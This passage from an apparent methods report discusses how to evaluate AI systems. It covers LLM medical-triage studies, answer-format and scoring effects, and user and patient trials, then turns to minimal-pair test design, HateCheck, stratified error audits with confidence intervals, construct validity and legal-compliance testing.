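The physicians accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The researchers then made 16 variants of each vignette by varying the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether there was a comment such as a friend's reassurance, and whether there was an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

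In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, mostly by advising a routine appointment. This over-triage rate was 34% for vignettes with test results and 95% for those without, and people at home seldom have test results.

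The 52% is based on the only four emergency vignettes that had a single correct triage level. These came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
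| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

All 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness, so they show how consistently the system makes a particular mistake, but not how many kinds of emergency it misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. Adding these to the main test would lower the under-triage rate from 33 of 64 (52%) to 33 of 192 (17%). Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers did not draw the cases from users' questions.

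The chatbot's explanations suggest what went wrong. For the asthma patient with test results, it described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

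The patient's race had no significant effect, but the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the ambiguous cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment from friends or family and 3.3% without one, although almost all of the shifted recommendations stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

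ChatGPT Health also failed to reliably display a banner with a crisis line, which is supposed to appear when a user may be suicidal. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood test results. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

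### How the answer format changes the result

The prompt in this test required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, state its confidence and choose one letter, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Few people consult a chatbot this way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much the format mattered.

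For one of them, they wrote their own asthma emergency and gave it to each of five models 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it in four responses (16%), and Gemini 3 Flash in six (24%). When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats. Across a wider set of 17 scenarios, the five models averaged 63.6% accuracy with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers.

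The other study was a replication that used one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes. Six models answered in four formats. A physician checked whether the patient-style messages preserved the facts and urgency of the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that did not.

| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
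| Original wording, answered in free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, answered in free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, with a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text had removed the failures in the asthma experiment, but here it tripled the rate of under-triage. An earlier version of the paper, which did not include the replication, argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now accept that this is not true in general.

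Part of the explanation is that the studies used different cases. The team's own ketoacidosis patient, for example, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, while the original patient had milder, earlier symptoms. The comparison over 17 scenarios also varied several things at once, including the model's general instructions and, in some messages, the amount of information.

Scoring probably matters most. A program can read a letter directly, but free text has to be converted into a category, which two language models did here. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the typical free-text answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often scored this as C. The scale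 has no level for "today", so advice to see someone within hours can get the same score as advice to wait until the day after tomorrow. When the tested models answered the patient-style messages in free text, every under-triaged emergency received a C.

About 60% of these free-text answers recommended more urgent care only on conditions the model had no information about, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In ordinary use the patient could reply, so the test scores the model's first reply as if it were the final advice.

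The researchers collected a new response for each format, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. To separate the two, they would have to score the same answers in several ways.

### Disagreement about the right answer

A physician on the team also labelled 24 of the models' answers, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed, without seeing the judges' scores. The physician then reviewed 15 contested answers, assessing separately what the model had recommended and what would have been appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, but the physician's choice of what was appropriate fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six.

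The judges had therefore mostly read the answers correctly, and much of the remaining dispute was about the reference labels. In particular, the physician did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If C were also acceptable for both asthma vignettes, only the two ketoacidosis vignettes in the original test would still be clear emergencies, and ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

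One physician's opinion on a small, difficult sample can't overturn labels that three others closely agreed on after consulting clinical guidelines. But when most of a study's main result depends on two labels, the testers should have a larger panel review those labels before publishing the result.

### Where the format has its effect

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, studied three smaller models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The classifiers were nearly perfect in both formats when they used activity from the vignette itself (AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00), but they did worse when they used activity from the point where the model was about to produce a letter.

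The information about urgency was therefore present in both formats, which differed most clearly when the model selected an answer. With patient-style messages, free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smaller Gemma model but lowered it by 10 points in the larger one, so an evaluator can't correct for the format by adding a fixed amount to every score. But these are small models, and a model doesn't necessarily use all the information that a classifier can extract from its activity.

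### What the two teams have shown

Ramaswamy and colleagues have shown that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health repeatedly advised waiting in one case of an asthma attack, and that its suicide banner appeared inconsistently. The answer format doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the format was the same with and without the blood tests. The team has not shown that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The press release from Mount Sinai, where most of the team works, makes that misreading more likely because it gives the rate without the number of emergency cases.

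Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that the measured rate depends heavily on how the tester asks the question and scores the answer. They have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. They tested other models because it was not available in their region. From the original data, they calculate that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%) in the variant they used, and they treat this as the fair comparison with their own results. But that variant was the only one of 16 in which ChatGPT Health sent the symptoms-only asthma case to the emergency department, so the 25% makes its performance look better than it was.

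The two teams' results agree on that case. The models in the replication rated it below D most of the time in every format. If the three original physicians are right about it, the models share a serious fault that changing the format doesn't remove.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Somewhat newer models still made such mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models each gave 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

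### Why "always send to emergency" can score well

In August 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes in Chinese (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*). Half of the vignettes required immediate emergency care, and the rest required an outpatient appointment or observation at home. The models' overall accuracy was 89%. Cai and colleagues point out that a rule sending everyone to the emergency department would be 50% accurate and miss no emergencies, but 25 patients would go there needlessly.

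If 45 of the 50 vignettes had been emergencies, always answering "emergency" would have scored 90% without using any information about the patient. On Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes, 28 of which accept D, the same rule would score 47% and under-triage nobody. Always answering C would score at least 57%, because C is acceptable for at least 34 of the 60. The models scored 82% in the replication, which is still well above that, but the margin is smaller than it would be over the 25% someone might expect from guessing among four letters.

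Emergencies are much rarer among the public than in these test sets. If 20 of 1,000 users have one, a rule that sends everyone to the emergency department sends 980 people there unnecessarily, a version of the base-rate problem that affects content moderation. A triage report should therefore give the mix of cases, the under-triage and over-triage rates at each level, and the best score possible from giving every case the same answer.

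The urology study also shows that the right category doesn't guarantee safe advice. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8-MAX never confused an emergency with a non-emergency in 150 responses each. Yet the urologists rated at least one response from every model as dangerous, meaning it could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. Across all six models, they rated 28 of 900 responses (3.1%) as dangerous.

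### Tests on real patients

Vignettes leave out much of what makes triage difficult, so researchers have also tested models on hospital records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians had assigned each patient to one of five urgency levels on arrival. Seven language models then assigned each patient a level based on age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

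The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.467 for DeepSeek. On average, all seven models assigned more urgency than the physicians, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Instant's average was the closest to the physicians', but when the models also predicted who needed hospital admission, it identified fewer than a quarter of those patients.

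Kappa, too, can miss differences between models. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa as DeepSeek, 0.465, but matched the physicians' answer exactly for only 43.6% of patients, compared with 59.4% for DeepSeek.

Although the patients were real, this study measured only whether the models chose the same triage categories as the physicians. The researchers did not track the patients' outcomes, so they could not tell who was right when a model and a physician disagreed. The physicians had also seen the patients, while the models had only the notes.

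Reference labels from hospitals also have faults. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) notes that triage protocols differ between countries and even between hospitals, and that nurses' initial assessments are prone to mistakes. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o reached a weighted kappa of 0.92 on case studies from an official triage handbook, but 0.60 on Korean hospital records and 0.56 on American ones. Missing information, faulty labels and local customs could contribute to the gap, and the model may also have seen the handbook in training.

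There is less evidence on tools that patients use before they reach a clinician. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that followed real patients as they used such a tool, and found four. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

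Different definitions of under-triage account for some of this range. The study with the 2% rate counted an urgent case as under-triage only if the mistake could have caused harm. The study with the 17.2% rate also reported that 97.6% of its assessments were "safe", because it counted many of the under-triaged patients as safe. None of the four studies compared accuracy between groups of patients, such as men and women.

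Alamoudi and colleagues' table of outcomes lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies, so their statement that no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool is weak evidence of safety. They add that England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety.

### People using a chatbot

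People with no medical training also have to be able to get good advice from the model and use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or used websites they trusted. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, chose among five courses of action ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

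| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 closely examined conversations, the user's opening message left out something important. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their results with the full scenario, and many users then left that condition out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

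Tests without human participants predicted these results poorly. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of their users succeeded on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their success on a scenario was only weakly related to real participants' success.

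That finding is relevant to a proposal by Fraile Navarro and colleagues to test models by letting them ask questions and receive scripted answers. Such a test would show whether a model asks for the right information, but not whether a frightened person would provide it.

The participants earned £2.25 for imagining that they were ill and frightened, and might have taken more care over their own symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details, but higher scores on complete vignettes would not show this.

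### A ladder of evidence

These studies measure different points between a model's answer and a patient's health. They can be arranged as a ladder on which each rung is closer to the norm and costs more to reach:

| Rung | What the evaluator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Category match | Written cases or records with reference labels | Clinicians' time to label the cases |
| Advice as understood | People who use the system and then state what they would do | Recruiting and paying participants |
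| Action taken | Contact with users a few days later | Consent, follow-up and people who don't reply |
| Care received | Records of when and how clinicians treated the user | Agreements with hospitals and protection of privacy |
| Harm avoided | Health outcomes with and without the system | A trial with thousands of patients or more |

Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies consult a chatbot. Given a complete description of each case, it would pick the right category for 950 of them. When they describe their own symptoms, 800 receive the right advice. If 90% of those understand it, 75% of those go to hospital, and 90% of those receive care in time, 486 people receive timely care as a result of the advice. Raising the chatbot's accuracy on complete descriptions from 95% to 99% would add about 20 people if everything else stayed in proportion, while raising the share who go to hospital from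 75% to 90% would add about 97.

Testing category match takes little effort. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their main responses in three days. To reach the second rung, Bean and colleagues needed about £2,900 in payments to participants, plus the work of seven doctors and the research team. In the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, one study, by Judson and colleagues, reached the third rung. It found that 53% of the patients whom the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored correct advice, and others may have rightly ignored bad advice. Only evidence from higher rungs could distinguish the two groups.

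Testing whether triage advice leads to serious harm requires many patients because such harm is rare. If 1% of users have an emergency, the system misses a tenth of those emergencies, and a tenth of the misses cause serious harm, we would expect one case among 10,000 users. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of nearly that size in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients over about three months.

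The officers with the model wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, a difference that was still not significant after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics. The researchers report an estimate that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths.

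The trial also measured whether the officers followed the model's advice, which an evaluation of the advice alone would not have measured. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious warning, and rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%.

Institutions can rarely carry out every level of testing before they start using a system, so some introduce it in stages. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial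 Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the company's use of AI.

An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

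If physicians find no dangerous error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. It could be as high as 1.2% after 250 renewals without a dangerous error, and 0.6% after 500 such decisions. Once physicians check only 10% of renewals, any particular error has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Rates like these may be tolerable for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose, so the length of each stage should depend on the severity of the worst likely mistake.

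A physician's approval, too, is evidence only of a category match. To reach the higher rungs, Nolla would have to ask patients whether they understood the instructions and used the treatment, and find out whether their skin improved or they needed other care. With a few hundred patients, it could send each a message after several weeks and phone those who don't answer.

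## Building test cases that separate the norm from the proxy

Following patients for weeks is expensive, so most evaluators will keep using prepared test cases, often drawn at random from real cases. Random sampling gives a good estimate of how often a system errs in ordinary use, but it does little to show whether the system applies the norm or only the proxy, because the two agree on most cases.

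Suppose a platform bans nudity except in health information, and one post in 200 falls under the exception. System A always applies the exception correctly and System B ignores it. On all other posts, each system is wrong 3% of the time. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, A would score about 97.0% and B about 96.5%. Chance can easily move either score by a percentage point, so the test would hardly distinguish them. On 100 posts that fall under the exception, A would score 100% and B would score 0%.

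### Writing minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* consists of two test cases that differ in a single feature. If the norm makes that feature relevant, the right verdict may depend on it, and the tester looks for a pair in which it does. If the norm ignores the feature, the verdict has to stay the same. A tester can build a set of pairs in five steps:

1. List the features the norm cares about. The elements and exceptions in the written statement of the norm supply most of them.
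2. List features the norm ignores but the system might respond to, such as a person's name or dialect.
3. Write several pairs for each feature and keep everything else constant. This can be difficult, since a change of name may suggest a different social class as well as a different ethnicity.
4. Record the required verdict for every case before running the system, and ask someone who did not write the cases to check it.
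5. Run each pair several times, and count it as passed only if both verdicts are right.

For the park that bans vehicles, the list might begin like this:

| The two cases | Does the norm care? | Required verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery van; the same model of van in use as an ambulance on a call | Yes | Fine; no fine |
| A car just inside the gate; the same car just outside | Yes | Fine; no fine |
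| An ambulance on a call; the same ambulance taking its crew to lunch | Yes | No fine; fine |
| A red car; a blue car of the same model | No | Fine; fine |
| An ambulance on a call by day; the same ambulance on a call by night | No | No fine; no fine |

A system that fines everybody gets half the verdicts right in the first three rows but passes none of the pairs. It passes the fourth row because it always gives the same answer and so never responds to an irrelevant feature. The tester should therefore report results for the first three rows separately from those for the fourth.

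The third row may reveal a problem that a better detector could not solve. If the two ambulances look identical in a photograph, the system lacks the information to apply the exception. The authority would have to connect the system to the dispatch records or send every ambulance photograph to a human reviewer.

Recording the verdicts in advance matters most for borderline cases, because a tester who has already seen the system fine the rider of a mobility scooter can usually find a reading of "vehicle" that makes the fine correct.

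### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to software that detects hate speech in English. They used *functional testing*, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one specified behaviour with cases written for it. They drew 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems catch people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it.

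The final suite has 29 tests, of which 18 contain different expressions of hate and 11 contain harmless posts that resemble them. The researchers made each harmless post by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". They left out behaviours that lacked broad consensus, such as humour. Five trained annotators then labelled each case, and the researchers removed every case built from a template that had produced a doubtful label, which left 3,728 cases.

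The table gives the percentage of cases that each of four systems classified correctly: two versions of BERT, a language model that was close to the best available for this task, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

| Test | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
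| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Posts that quote hate to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All cases | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

On ordinary test data, the BERT models scored about 70 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Those scores did not indicate that the models would misjudge seven in eight negated statements. The three models that detected most of the hate seem to have relied heavily on hateful words and phrases, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed their meaning. SiftNinja's score of 96.2% is no better evidence of understanding, because the model labelled nearly everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful posts.

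The templates also provided pairs that differ only in which group they mention, a feature the norm ignores. Röttger and colleagues inserted seven groups into the same sentences. The first version of BERT classified 69% to 74% of the cases correctly for six of the groups, but only 35% of those about women. Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

A good result on such a suite is weaker evidence than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues note that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts. Each HateCheck case is a single short text, so the suite can't test an exception that depends on an image, an earlier message or the speaker's identity, as many exceptions in platform rules do.

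### Later tests of variants and repetition

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to other languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. People who know the language and the local law therefore need to review the list of features before anyone translates the cases.

In PolicyShiftGuard, a more recent test of image moderation, Song and colleagues have a system judge the same picture under different policies. This is in effect a minimal pair in which the rule changes and the facts do not. If the policies require different verdicts but the system gives the same one, it is responding to the picture and not to the rule.

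*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions consistently. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all the variants in a family correctly across repeated tries.

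Part of this fall comes from requiring more correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better than this, which suggests that their mistakes cluster on particular questions. This is useful because a tester can look for the causes of those clusters. In this case, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception.

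Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. It doesn't test a legal norm either, but many norms require an institution to treat like cases alike, and trying each case only once can't show whether a system does so.

Repeated tests should use different wordings of the prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 multiple-choice questions under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Under one set-up, a question's measured difficulty had a reliability of at most 0.65 for any model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over all 32 raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that performed better than chance. By the standard formula for averaging repeated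 measurements, a model at 0.65 would need about three set-ups to reach 0.85, and a model at 0.3 would need about 13. One failed pair under one prompt is therefore a reason to test further, but not enough to establish a finding.

### Auditing the cases where two readings disagree

Minimal pairs show which mistakes a system makes, but not how common they are in practice. To measure that, an auditor needs real decisions. The auditor can still focus on the informative ones by getting a second reading of each. The second reading could come from a different model or from the same model with the full rule in its prompt.

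Suppose a system has made 10,000 yes/no decisions, and the second reading differs on 800 of them. The auditor draws 200 at random from those 800 and another 200 from the remaining 9,200. A panel then applies the norm to all 400 cases without seeing either earlier decision.

| | Decisions | Reviewed | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings agree | 9,200 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 184 |
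| Readings disagree | 800 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 94 | 544 |

The estimated error rate is 544 in 10,000, or 5.4%, and two thirds of the errors lie in the 800 disagreements. Dividing 94 by 400 without weighting the groups would give 23.5%. An auditor who reviewed only the disagreements and assumed the rest were correct would report 3.6% and miss a third of the errors. Two models trained on similar data can easily make the same mistake.

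The second reading is useful for finding cases to review, but it should not replace the system's decisions. When two readings differ on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so the second reading is wrong in the other 55% of the disagreements, or 440 cases. Both readings are wrong in another 184 cases, so the second reading makes 624 errors in total. Adopting it throughout would have raised the institution's error rate from 5.4% to 6.2%.

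A confidence interval shows how far the estimate could be off because the panel reviewed only a sample. Let W be a group's share of all decisions, p the share of its sample that was wrong, and n the number reviewed. The standard error of the combined estimate is

√(W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With these figures it is

√(0.92² × 0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.08² × 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.0095,

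or 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 7.3%.

This formula treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, which is a poor approximation when one group has only four errors. A better method starts with a separate interval for each group. The Wilson interval, which copes well with small counts, runs from 0.8% to 5.0% where the readings agree and from 38% to 52% where they disagree. The auditor takes the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, multiplies it by the group's share, and combines the two distances:

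√((0.92 × 3.03)² + (0.08 × 6.92)²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The same calculation with the lower limits gives 1.2 points, so the interval runs from 4.2% to 8.3%. If a contract required an error rate below 8%, a reader relying on the simpler interval would wrongly conclude that the audit had shown compliance.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreements because there are so many of them, even though few are wrong. Suppose the panel has time for another 600 reviews. Reviewing 600 more disagreements would cover all 800 but lower the simple margin only from 1.9 points to 1.8. Reviewing 600 more agreements would lower it to about 1.0, if the panel still finds 2% wrong.

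A simple random sample of 400 decisions would have had a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so dividing the sample into groups improved the precision only slightly. The larger benefit is that the panel found 94 errors to study instead of about 22. The auditor can sort these errors by the element or exception the system got wrong and write new minimal pairs for each.

The variants in a set of minimal pairs tend to fail together, like the 16 versions of each ChatGPT Health vignette, so confidence intervals for scores on them have to be calculated differently. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how this was done for that exam. Whole families of questions are drawn at random, with replacement, and the score is recalculated, 10,000 times. The spread of those scores reflects 136 families rather than 544 separate questions.

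### Evidence that a test measures the norm

A precise estimate is useful only if the test has construct validity. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sets out the kinds of evidence that psychologists use to assess it. For a test that is supposed to measure compliance with a moderation rule, they would be:

- *Content* evidence: the cases cover every element and exception of the rule, not only those that are easy to score.
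- *Criterion* evidence: the score is related to an outside result that matters, such as the share of live removals that a full review finds wrongful.
- *Convergent* evidence: the score agrees with other measures of compliance with the same rule.
- *Discriminant* evidence: the score does not follow something unrelated, such as the length of the posts. Coston's test for predictive algorithms turns this requirement into a statistical procedure.

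Content is usually the easiest to check, because a reviewer needs only the norm and the test cases. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to state falsehoods, and no question concerned evading human oversight. Even very high scores on all these benchmarks would therefore provide no evidence about whether a model evades oversight.

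Criterion evidence, which shows whether a test score predicts the real outcome, is harder to obtain and more often disappointing. For example, in the study of people using medical chatbots, high scores on exam questions did not predict whether users would succeed on the matching scenario.

A tester should also check what a trivial system would score, such as the rule that sends every patient to the emergency department. According to Caban, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark, so a score of 40% there would be almost no evidence of ability.

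Many published tests come with little evidence that they measure what they should. Bean and co-authors reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises the results: more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly less than half were published without any argument or evidence for their construct validity. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review supports a weaker conclusion, that users can't tell which benchmarks are valid, since a test may measure what it should even if its developers never showed that it does.

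Testers of legal norms have an advantage over testers of "reasoning" because someone has the authority to define what they are testing. A legislature can define an offence, and courts can settle what its elements mean. Branford and Kraft describe a framework by Wallach and colleagues in which researchers turn a loose concept into an explicit definition before they design the measurement. In a legal test, that definition is the reading of the norm that the responsible lawyer has adopted. If the test report states that reading, a critic can dispute it without disputing the scores.

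Total scores are seldom enough to check any of this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish every question, response and individual score, because averages hide faulty questions and unintended shortcuts. HateCheck's results support this argument. The first BERT model classified 39.5% of the reclaimed-slur cases correctly overall, but it got every case right for one slur and every case wrong for three others, with fewer than 20 cases for each of these slurs.

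### Methods for testing compliance with the law

Researchers have tested language models on legal knowledge far more often than on obedience to the law. A model that passes a bar exam may still make fraudulent claims when a user asks it to write an advertisement, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They propose seven methods for measuring compliance. The table applies each to one of their examples, an AI agent that builds websites and has to respect copyright.

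| Method | Possible use for the website agent |
|---|---|
| Broad benchmarks | Score hundreds of tasks across different countries and areas of law |
| Expert review | Ask a copyright lawyer to read finished sites and look for problems the benchmark has no category for |
| Realistic environments | Give the agent a browser and record what it copies and whether it seeks permission |
| Human studies | Give web designers the same tasks and compare how often they infringe |
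| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the prompt, the available tools and the randomness of the model's output, and see whether the result holds |
| Observational studies | Sample sites that customers have built with the agent |
| Adversarial testing | Have testers press the agent to copy a competitor's photographs |

A tester could build several of the test cases as minimal pairs. One pair could offer the agent the same photograph under two licences, one that permits commercial use and one that forbids it. Another could keep the task the same and change the country, since Kolt and colleagues stress that a system has to work out which jurisdiction's law applies.

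The methods also compensate for one another's weaknesses. Observational studies use real behaviour but can't show what would have happened under a different licence. A benchmark can show this, but developers have a reason to tune their systems to it. Kolt and colleagues describe the field as new and their own discussion as a guide to future work, so the list is a set of proposals that no one has shown to be sufficient. An auditor with a small budget would probably learn most by having a lawyer review a few dozen finished sites, and could then write pairs for the problems the lawyer found.

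### Whether the panel is just another proxy

All these methods compare a system's outputs with somebody's judgement of what the norm requires. A critic can object that this judgement is a proxy too. The panel's answers are wrong at some unknown rate, and checking them requires a second panel, whose answers also need checking.

The evidence that experts are unreliable is strong. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on examiners. In one study, 28 graders of programming work used the same marking guide but had almost no agreement beyond chance, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a set of British medical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about 1 in 25 pass or fail results. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 experts judged whether AI conversations met various criteria, and pairs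 of experts gave the same rating 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

When the system's errors are rare, even a small rate of panel error can distort an audit. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the panel found 2% wrong among those on which the two readings agreed. A panel that mistakenly marked 2% of correct decisions as wrong would report the same figure even if the system had made no errors there, so all 184 estimated errors could be the panel's.

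To investigate this, the auditor can ask a second group of reviewers to judge the four condemned decisions again, mixed with some that the first panel cleared so that the reviewers can't guess which are which. The auditor can also include cases that a court has already decided. Where reviewers remain divided, the auditor can report a range rather than convene another panel. Suppose the panel split three to two on 30 of the 90 errors it found among the disagreements, and on 10 of the 110 decisions it cleared. The system's overall error rate is 4.2% if all 40 close cases are counted as correct and 5.8% if they are all counted as errors, before allowing for sampling uncertainty.

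Agreement within the panel is necessary but not sufficient. Caban proposes that when scores decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with the law, the raters should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts in the ImpactBench study reached between 0.12 and 0.54. Caban also warns that distorted material can mislead all the raters in the same way, as when five moderators read a poor translation of a caption and all miss the words "breast cancer".

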